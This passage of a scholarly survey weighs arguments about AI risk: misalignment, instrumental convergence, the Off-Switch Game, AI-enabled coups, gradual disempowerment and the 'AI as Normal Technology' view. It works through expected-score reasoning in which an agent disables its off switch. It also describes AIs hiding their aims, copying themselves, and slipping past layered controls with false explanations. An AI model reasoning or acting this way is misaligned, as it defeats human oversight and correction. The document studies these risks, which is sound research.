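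Neither failure poses much risk in chess. The rules define winning exactly, so developers can reward the outcome they want. An engine that learned to treat keeping its queen as a goal in itself would only play worse chess.

Thorstad grants that we should expect some misalignment. But a system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned without being dangerous, and the argument requires systems that give other goals more weight than the harm of disempowering humanity. He doubts that the Lego and key cases are evidence for misalignment of that kind, because they involve simple systems that cannot understand instructions as language models can. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as in a scenario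 by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model said it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

Defenders of the argument can reply that understanding an aim is different from having it. A model can describe what people want because its training text is full of such descriptions, while later training may reward it for something else. Thorstad's test mostly measures the ability to describe what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares, two long-standing critics of AGI development, make a related point in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by comparing training with evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but it produced people who enjoy sweeteners that contain almost no energy. People can know why they evolved a sweet tooth and still buy the sweeteners. The analogy shows that such a gap can arise, but not how large it will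 be in AI systems, because developers keep testing and retraining them and evolution did nothing similar.

### Why an agent might protect itself

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that an intelligent system would care about its own survival. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved. Because AI did not evolve, they argued, intelligence alone would not give it that instinct or an impulse to dominate.

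Defenders can accept all of this. They claim that agents with very different final goals share intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources, which is known as instrumental convergence. Russell gives the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if somebody switches it off.

Suppose, for example, that an agent scores 1 if it finishes a task and 0 otherwise. There is a 10% chance that its operator will shut it down first, and disabling the off switch takes time that lowers its score by 0.02. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it disables the switch, its score is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. An agent that picks the higher score will disable the switch, even though the calculation gives no value to survival itself and the task could be almost anything. If disabling the switch lowered the score by more than 0.10,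 leaving it alone would score higher.

A chess engine also fails to win if its owner closes the program mid-game. But it can only output moves, so it does not have the option worth 0.98.

The calculation assumes that the task is certainly worth doing and that shutdown is an accident. Designers might avoid both assumptions, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops them. In the game, a robot tries to maximise what is good for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. A rational person stops only harmful actions, so by waiting the robot keeps the benefit of good actions and avoids the harm of bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other choices, and is strictly better whenever the robot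 is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

With the same numbers, the answer reverses if the 10% is the chance that the task would do harm worth −1 and the operator shuts the agent down in exactly those cases. Leaving the switch alone still yields 0.90, but disabling it now yields 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.78.

This reversal requires an operator with good judgment. In the last two rows of the table, the operator sometimes makes the wrong decision, whether the task is good or bad.

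| What the agent takes to be true | Leave the switch | Disable it |
|---|---|---|
| The task is certainly good; a 10% chance of shutdown by accident | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| A 10% chance that the task is harmful; the operator never errs | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| A 10% chance that the task is harmful; the operator errs 15% of the time | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| A 1% chance that the task is harmful; the operator errs 5% of the time | 0.94 | 0.96 |

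In this example the agent defers only while the operator's error rate stays below the chance of harm plus 0.02. As the agent becomes surer that its task is good, it tolerates fewer human mistakes. This is sometimes desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch within the child's reach. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too unsure of what people want will ask so often that it becomes useless.

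A larger difficulty is that the robot in the game already has the basic aim of doing what is good for the person. The loss-of-control argument is that training may fail to instil that aim. The game therefore shows developers what aim a system should have, but they would still have to find a way to train a real system to have it.

### Critics of instrumental convergence

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that people often confuse whether resources would help an agent reach its goals with whether the agent will try to get them. Being a billionaire would help most people with their goals, yet few try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, in the off-switch example, an agent might benefit from having the switch disabled but still not find disabling it worth the effort.

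Gallow then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, so that no outcome is more likely than another to please it. In any single choice between two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is somewhat more likely to choose those with predictable results. Over a sequence of decisions, it also tends to preserve its own desires and keep more choices open. These biases are modest. In one example, the agent's chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources, and notes that keeping a highly disruptive agent alive may make the future less predictable. Even the bias towards preserving desires is open to dispute, because Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*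 that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals.

Gallow's assumption of random desires is the weak point in applying his result to real systems, and he says it is open to question. Developers train agents to complete tasks, and shutdown interrupts most tasks, so the off-switch example is more realistic than random desires would suggest. But training can also penalise tampering with switches, which would make an agent less inclined to disable one, so we can't predict from intelligence alone whether an agent would resist shutdown.

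Other researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour staying on. Turner and colleagues (2021) define an agent's power in a given state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible rewards. They prove that states with more options give more power under most ways of distributing the rewards. An agent that is off has only one option, to stay off. As a simplified case, suppose an agent can end up either off or in one of three rooms, and someone randomly assigns the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four outcomes. Being off gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time.

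Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a huge network of harmless states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. By the same counting, most agents would enter Dreamland, and developers would have an easy way to make them safe. One could answer that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland is much like being off, but then the number of states would be a poor guide to what the agent will do. Thorstad adds that values are not assigned at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman at a street crossing than to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

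His most important objection is that instrumental convergence supports the fear of catastrophe only if it shows that many kinds of agent would pursue power as far as permanent control over humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks that kind of control. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this point. They compare AI systems with states, which seek power but do not destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

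These criticisms seriously weaken the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of any superintelligence. They weaken the five-step argument less, because it requires only that some systems go wrong. Carlsmith's premise is that "some such misaligned systems" will seek power, while Thorstad asks for proof about a wide range of agents. Whether Carlsmith's narrower claim is true depends on how developers train particular systems, and experiments can test it. Researchers have already seen current models resist shutdown in some tests, although that is far from seeking control over humanity.

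### Success and permanence

To escape correction, a system needs abilities that people would find hard to counter. Stockfish is superhuman at chess, but that skill doesn't enable it to hack a power station. According to Bengio and colleagues, a general agent could copy itself onto other computers, break into critical infrastructure, influence leaders, and pay people to do physical work that robots cannot yet do. While it was weaker than its operators, it would have reason to hide its aims. They think a bargain between such a system and humanity would last only while neither side could be sure of winning a conflict.

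Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest, saying that the system would almost certainly win if it were superintelligent. Their reasoning resembles Aguirre's remark about chess engines, except that they think the winner can be safely predicted. The comparison is helpful, but chess players start with equal forces and can see the whole board. A new AI system would start with few resources of its own, depend on other people's electricity and chips, and be unable to see everything its opponents were doing. Yudkowsky and Soares's book is also about superintelligence, so its warning applies to AGI only if AGI is that capable or soon leads to something that is.

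Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are less pessimistic in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans. They expect general abilities to grow without large sudden jumps as computing power and research effort increase, which would let developers find mistaken assumptions as they go. In case training fails, they would treat the model like an untrusted employee, with limited access and constant monitoring. But they expect supervision to become harder as systems surpass their supervisors, and they find it plausible that AI-driven research will leave little time to react.

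The last step in the argument is that the harm could be permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves the word "existential" for harms from which humanity could never recover its full potential. It classes a disaster that strikes about a tenth of the world's population as catastrophic if recovery remains possible. This difference affects policy because people usually make technologies safer by learning from accidents, as when the owner of a bad chess engine loses a game and installs a better one. They cannot learn from an accident that ends their control.

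A loss of control could be temporary, though. A rogue agent that ran for a month on stolen computers could do great damage and still leave people able to stop it. Thorstad notes that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment", many instances of which would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. The argument therefore supports a risk of some serious loss of control better than it supports a risk of human extinction.

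### Whether generality or agency carries the risk

The five steps do not distinguish generality from autonomy. Bengio and colleagues try to separate them with a design they call "Scientist AI", which would have very broad knowledge but no goals of its own. One part would produce theories that explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was true.

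Even a forecast can affect the world, since a prediction about an election might change the result. To prevent this, users could ask what would happen in an imagined world where the system did not exist. Scientists could use the answers to choose experiments. Developers could also use the system as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and they would block the action if that probability was too high.

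If the design works, generality alone does not lead to loss of control. Pursuing a goal is not enough either. Stockfish pursues one, but its goal, knowledge and actions are all confined to the chessboard. Loss of control seems to require a system that is both general and goal-directed. Bengio and colleagues' list of ways to make agents safer fits this reading, because it includes restricting a system's knowledge to one domain and limiting its actions and how far ahead it can plan.

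The separation may be hard to maintain. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a user could ask Scientist AI how to achieve a goal, follow its advice, report the result and ask again. Repeating this would turn the predictor into an agent. This wouldn't work with AlphaFold, which can't give such advice. Generality thus makes it easy to add agency later, and companies have a strong commercial reason to do so.

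Scientist AI is also a research plan. Its strongest safety guarantees apply only as computing power grows without limit, and a real system would only approximate the right probabilities. For now, the proposal is more useful for identifying the source of the risk than for removing it.

### Power that no longer depends on people

The argument about power starts with the idea that even a general system with no goals could do much of the thinking that firms and governments now pay people to do. Rulers have always needed others to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

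*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Someone at an AI company might build secret loyalties into systems that an army later adopts. A small group might keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, hack and develop weapons faster than anyone could respond. The report recommends rules against using AI in these ways, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of powerful capabilities so that no group has them alone.

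Automating one occupation would not free a government from depending on its workers' cooperation. Face-recognition software lets a government watch more people with fewer officers, but it still needs police to make arrests and clerks to pay the police, and any of these groups can go on strike. Only a system, or a collection of systems, that could replace nearly all of these workers would make their refusal to work harmless to the government.

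Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower route that doesn't require anyone to plot. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. People earn money by working, and firms make what people want because people have money to spend. Governments depend on the same people for taxes. If AI did most of the work, these ties would weaken even if every AI system did what its owner intended.

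Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other tasks. A calculator still needs someone who knows which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over that judgement as well, which would leave displaced workers with few other jobs to move to. Firms that kept people in charge would lose to faster rivals, and people would have less reason to learn skills that AI might soon replace.

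In the milder outcome, people would live comfortably on investments or state payments but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

People might prevent both outcomes by keeping shares in AI companies, taxing the companies heavily and voting to protect their own position. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the politicians and public opinion that these measures depend on. Oil-rich states offer some evidence, because their governments can raise money without relying much on their citizens' work. Some are autocracies, but Norway, which had strong institutions before it had oil revenues, has remained a democracy. That suggests the outcome depends heavily on the institutions a country already has, but the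 comparison is imperfect because even Norway still needs its people to staff its oil industry, army and civil service.

The pace is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for all assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might provoke a political reaction that slows the technology long before people lose the power to react. Kulveit and colleagues give a plausible mechanism for this loss of influence, but they do not show that it would happen before such a reaction took effect.

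A different weakness of the coup scenario is that it needs one group to gain an overwhelming lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first state to build AGI could completely dominate the others. A rival with nuclear weapons might still deter that state. They warn, however, that merely believing in such dominance is dangerous, because a state that expects to lose the race could start a war to stop it. A coup within one country would need a much smaller lead. Its leaders would need AI that could replace soldiers as well as planners, and present systems are weakest at physical work.

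These arguments about power rely on generality more directly than the loss-of-control argument does, because one narrow system cannot replace a whole society's workers. They do not require a sharp threshold at AGI, however. Each new kind of work that AI can do makes some people less able to withhold cooperation, so the risk could grow gradually and become different in kind only once AI can do almost all kinds of work.

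### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

Shah and colleagues group severe harms by cause, because different causes call for different safeguards. They say the groups apply to AI in general as well as AGI.

| Risk area | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help with an attack on infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend | It gives convincing answers that it has the information to recognise as false |
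| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm arises among many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Gradual disempowerment would fit here |

Narrow systems can clearly cause three of these kinds of harm. Criminals can misuse an image generator, a credit-scoring model can make mistakes, and many trading programs together can destabilise a market. Misalignment is the exception, at least for a chess engine, which has no information about what its developer intends beyond the game. The loss-of-control argument is about misalignment. But Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" so broadly that it includes biases a model has learned without any hidden plan. Today's general-purpose models can therefore be misaligned in their sense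 without being AGI.

The paper focuses on misuse and misalignment. It does not cover mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering should make severe ones unlikely, or structural risks, because a developer can do little about them without new laws or institutions. This scope is reasonable for a technical team, but it leaves gradual disempowerment for others to solve.

A coup by the leaders of an AI company doesn't fit any of the four areas well. The developer would intend the harm and the system would do as the developer wished, so it would be neither misuse, as Shah and colleagues define it, nor misalignment. It would not clearly be a structural risk either, because a single person's change of mind might have prevented it. Shah and colleagues say their areas are not exhaustive. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotters would have to trust their AI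 systems with power and could hardly use people to check them, which would make it easy for misaligned systems to seize power.

Making systems more obedient would reduce that danger but could make the coup itself easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user with terrible aims. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. One example would be a system that refused to help anyone seize power, including its developer, though the developer would have to accept a limit on its control over the system.

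## The view that AI remains a normal technology

In the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue that what an AI system can do is very different from what it could bring about in the world. The loss-of-control argument depends on inferring the second from the first. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies greatly, but over decades. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

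In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today, with people spending more and more of their working time controlling it. This is their median expectation. They attach no probabilities to it and don't guess what might come afterwards. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant or predictable. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea.

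*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, applies the argument to AGI. They think no test would settle whether a company had built AGI, and that its arrival alone would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently. By contrast, the first atomic explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb soon changed world politics. Kapoor and Narayanan ask readers to imagine a much better version of o3, a model that OpenAI had recently trained to search the web and use other tools. Asked to play chess, it could download a chess engine and beat anyone. It would meet some definitions of AGI but would probably still fail at many real jobs, and it could not learn new skills from experience. On this view, no particular level of capability makes AI dangerous in a new way.

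### From invention to diffusion

Kapoor and Narayanan divide AI's progress into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use increases, and they later split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. The examples in the table come from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

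| Stage | What it produces | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | New methods and abilities | Large language models | Computing costs; collecting data from the real world |
| Innovation | Products | An AI code editor | Making an unpredictable model dependable enough for a particular job |
| Early adoption | First uses | Individuals creating simple apps | Learning where the product helps and where it fails |
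| Adaptation | Changed organisations, laws and habits | Extreme personalisation | Decisions that many people have to make together |

Rapid progress in the first stage does not necessarily speed up the others. Air traffic control in the United States still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. In an interview with the publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan called adaptation the last and most time-consuming step.

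Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to write in 2026 about the gap between a model's abilities and a dependable product. In February, they announced a paper that tries to measure how far agents' reliability lags behind their capability. In May, Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues replied that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems on the internet. The five also accepted that agents can now work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck, and they credited Google for publishing the cost.

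### Safety limits in high-stakes uses

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are most serious. In earlier work they compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, based on predictions such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

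One reason for this caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This was an excellent clue in old records, because it meant that a doctor had already found the disease, but it was useless for patients who had not yet been diagnosed.

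Regulation slows adoption further. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. When a new danger appears, Kapoor and Narayanan expect regulators to respond, as they did after the 2010 "Flash Crash", a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Their response included circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

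But the sepsis tool, the risk scores and the trading programs are all narrow AI. A hospital has to buy and install a sepsis tool, which gives the hospital and its regulators a chance to refuse it, while a doctor can open a general-purpose chatbot on a phone without asking anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan respond by citing an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors said they used AI, much of it for mundane tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before, and doctors remain liable for malpractice whatever the chatbot advises. The survey suggests that doctors were using general-purpose AI cautiously in 2024, but it can't show whether they will remain cautious once chatbots are usually right.

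### Factory electrification

"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example, drawing on a study by the economic historian Paul David. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine, so the machines had to stand where the belts could reach. When owners first switched to electricity, many replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept everything else, which saved them little.

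The large gains came when engineers gave machines their own small motors. Owners could then arrange a factory in the order of the work, as a production line. This meant new buildings, new ways of supervising production, more freedom for workers to act, and different hiring and training. Firms in many industries had to discover this by trial and error. The benefits didn't show clearly in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

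A company that adds a chatbot but leaves its office unchanged resembles a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old factory layout. If the comparison holds, even an AGI would not have its full effect until firms reorganised around it.

Electrification may be too convenient an example. Krugman, an economist, thinks it is a good comparison but gives equal weight to two other episodes. The productivity boom after the Second World War did not depend on radical new technology, and the boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. History therefore gives no single timetable that AI must follow.

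The 40-year delay applied to electricity's benefits, but a badly insulated wire could kill someone the day it was installed. This limit of the analogy is more important for assessing risk, because slow productivity gains do not imply slow harm.

### How quickly people have taken up AI

In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan dispute the common claim that ChatGPT's early growth proves AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but they reply that such figures count people who try a product. After another year, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. They also object to comparing it with Facebook or Instagram, which are of little use until a person's friends join.

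They look instead at how much people use AI and for what. In one survey, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, two years after the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most people used AI so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the researchers estimated that it raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a gain of about 25% during the hours when people used AI, so the total gain was small because they used it for so few hours.

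Use of the most capable systems was lower still. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day. Use then rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. That people had ignored a capability for most of a year supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view, but the sharp rise counts against it, because it shows that a company can remove a barrier for hundreds of millions of users with one change to its product.

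These surveys and usage figures are one to two years old, so they are a poor guide to how much people use AI now. The broader economy showed little sign of disruption in spring 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about safety, accepted their account of the economy at the time because American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even occupations that had looked vulnerable were gaining jobs.

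### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan say a reader can accept either their argument about safety or their argument about the economy without accepting the other. The safety argument starts by distinguishing capability from power. Capability is a system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people connect it to and permit it to do. They think Amodei mixes the two when he describes "powerful AI". Proving theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments are kinds of power that somebody would have to grant.

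Medical research illustrates the difference between an AI system's capability and the autonomy people give it. However much a system knew about disease, it could not do a medical researcher's whole job unless people allowed it to run large experiments on patients. Kapoor and Narayanan think people shouldn't allow this and won't. Feng and colleagues, and Morris and colleagues, also treat autonomy as something people choose separately from capability.

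Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so does not look particularly hard. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The company could cap each payment, restrict the agent to a list of approved accounts, require an employee to confirm anything unusual, and keep logs that the agent cannot edit. None of these measures depends on knowing what the agent is trying to do, and banks already apply most of them to people.

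Multiple controls help because one can catch what another misses. If three checks each miss one bad payment in ten, and their failures are unrelated, only one bad payment in a thousand gets through. But if the same trick defeats all three, one in ten gets through. A narrow program that matches invoices has little means of finding such a trick, while a general agent might write a false explanation that satisfies the employee and also split the payment to stay under the cap. The distinction between capability and power is sound, but capability can help a system gain power that nobody meant to grant it. How well ordinary controls work on a general system is therefore a practical question that can't be answered from the definition alone.

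### Accidents, misuse and misalignment

Kapoor and Narayanan trust companies to prevent most accidents because it is in their interest. A business that lets an unreliable system act without supervision loses money and customers, and they argue in AI Snake Oil that this has restrained developers of self-driving cars, AI assistants and other products. Where the incentive is too weak, they want regulation to strengthen it. They admit that developers of general-purpose AI have missed failures that look obvious in hindsight. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because nobody had expected users to continue for more than a few turns. Microsoft could fix the chatbot afterwards because little depended on it.

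In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their argument about slow diffusion does not apply to misuse, because a criminal does not have to wait for a hospital to change its procedures. In their view, the risk from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can withstand and recover from attacks.

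Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers as a precedent for AI's effect on cyberattacks. These programs feed software enormous numbers of unusual inputs to find the ones that break it. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders know their own systems better and can test them from the inside. The transition was still difficult, and in the early years of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to cause another difficult period, and they name schools, hospitals and power grids as poorly defended. They also note that an attacker who gets information about biological weapons from AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make each of these harder to obtain, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

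They call this approach resilience and prefer it to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation works to some degree because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and by their estimate, models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Thompson replies that AI is abnormal because its dangerous abilities surprise even its developers, which makes it hard to prepare the right defence. Kapoor and Narayanan's best answer is that screening DNA orders helps whatever the source of the threat. That works for dangers people already recognise, but preparing for unfamiliar ones is harder, and by their own account the US government has been slow to fund defences against even the familiar ones.

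"AI as Normal Technology" bases its treatment of misalignment on the distinction between capability and power. The argument doesn't depend on LeCun's claim that machines lack a drive to survive. Even if some systems have unintended aims, people can still be expected to contain them, because many of the limits on a system lie outside it and it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a more capable payments agent still can't sign a contract that only a director may sign.

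### Harm that does not wait for diffusion

Kapoor and Narayanan hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. But developers use their own models long before selling them. A misaligned model could introduce flaws into Anthropic's own research, for example, even if it had no outside customers. One can call this internal deployment, so it does not strictly contradict the essay, but it avoids most of the delays the essay describes. A software engineer at an AI company does not need a medical regulator's approval and is usually eager to try the newest model. Safety would then depend almost entirely on the quality of the company's internal controls, which are a much narrower safeguard than the laws and customs of a whole society.

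*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is therefore like past technologies. A disease can also spread slowly for a while. The reply nevertheless suggests that Kapoor and Narayanan's policy conclusions may be right, since adversaries will use AI to attack and defenders must keep up.

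Software agents may also spread faster than electric motors did. An agent can use the email and spreadsheets a firm already has, so the firm need not rebuild anything. If it could also learn the firm's habits by reading old messages, it would do some of the adapting itself. Kapoor and Narayanan are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements" for workers. They observed in May 2025 that nobody had yet released a useful agent for booking travel, although the task looks trivial. Agents have improved much since then, so that example is now weak evidence. Their more durable point is that the slowest part of a process is often one that agents don't speed up. If lawyers draft faster, for example, disputes may simply get longer, because the other side has the same tools.

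Competition could weaken the controls, as both Bengio and colleagues and Kulveit and colleagues warn. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, that unsafe products are bad business, is convincing when the company itself suffers for its failures. For example, a company can lose its permission to operate if its self-driving car hits someone. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on strangers, is hard to trace, or worries managers less than a competitor's lead. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that regulation will sometimes be necessary, so their optimism depends partly on governments they describe as poor at ordinary policymaking.

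### The exchange with the AI 2027 forecasters

Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay two weeks after *AI 2027*, the scenario in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027, and readers have compared the two ever since. Members of both groups have debated each other in public. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, disputed in a long response that advanced AI would spread slowly and that control without alignment would be enough.

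Much of the disagreement is over which issue is central. Alexander thinks it is recursive self-improvement, and he was surprised that the essay barely mentions it. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the AI as Normal Technology guide that even self-improving systems would meet obstacles that better design cannot remove. They also think AI research is nowhere near that point.

They also argued over whether AI could far surpass people at forecasting elections and similar events. Alexander said there was no reason to expect evolution to have made people the best possible forecasters. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that they had never measured human ability by biology. They compare AI with trained teams using simple computer tools, and they think such teams already learn nearly everything they can from the available data. In chess, by contrast, more computation keeps producing better moves.

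Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, wrote an essay in 2021 predicting what the next five years would bring. Kapoor and Narayanan call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he conceded that he was mostly wrong about the direction of its effects on society. This record gives Kapoor and Narayanan some support, since it is what one would expect if effects depend on much more than capability. It is also a reason to take Kokotajlo's technical forecasts seriously.

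The two groups agree on more than their reputations suggest. In September 2025 they were drafting a joint statement with help from the researcher Nicholas Carlini. The 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as policies that people on both sides support. Kapoor and Narayanan also said in 2025 that self-improvement could prove them wrong and that the world needs early warning of it. They do not think the two views can be averaged into a moderate one, because each rests on a different account of how technology affects society, and they expect that if their own view is wrong, it is entirely wrong.

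### What would count against the view

Kapoor and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving, so an impressive new model would not refute them, and they tell readers not to treat a disappointing one as support. They are converting their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project for testing agents, into a warning system that reports when agents become capable enough to transform a particular kind of work. If agents passed such a threshold and the work then changed within months, that would be strong evidence against the claim about slow diffusion. It would be even stronger evidence if hospitals or courts began to hand serious decisions to general-purpose models without close supervision.

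"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Researchers can test the first prediction by entering AI systems in forecasting tournaments against expert teams. The second is harder to test because researchers would have to show that people acted against their own interests. A system that raised more money for charity than a skilled fundraiser would be persuasive, but the donors might be glad they gave.

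Other parts of the view are difficult to refute. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their central claim, that a long chain of human decisions separates capability from impact, will strike many readers as almost a tautology. The view is also partly advice, so if a company gave an agent wide access with no supervision and disaster followed, they could fairly say that the company had ignored them. A system that escaped well-designed and properly applied controls would be stronger evidence against them.

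## The views that generality is not what makes AI dangerous

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the arrival of AGI would make AI dangerous in a new way. Two other groups also reject AGI as the test of danger, for different reasons that don't depend on each other. Some people who worry about catastrophes think a single dangerous ability could cause one, so a government that waits for AGI may act too late. Critics of the AI industry think talk of AGI helps the companies that sell AI by drawing attention away from the harm AI already does.

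### One dangerous ability

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, a 2026 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that people who doubt AGI is coming are wrong to dismiss catastrophic risk, as they often do. An expert who wanted to make a new biological weapon would need a model with strong biological abilities, and it wouldn't matter whether the model could also draft a contract.

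Transformer predicts that if models stay as uneven as they are now, the first society-wide harm will come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda on how AI could contribute to human extinction, had already argued in 2020 that AI need not be human-level, general or superintelligent to pose that risk.

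*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) raises the concern that narrow systems could also make an existing danger worse. Nuclear war is the clearest example. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system built only to detect missile launches reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The system was much simpler than modern AI, but its error could have contributed to a catastrophe because its warnings informed decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

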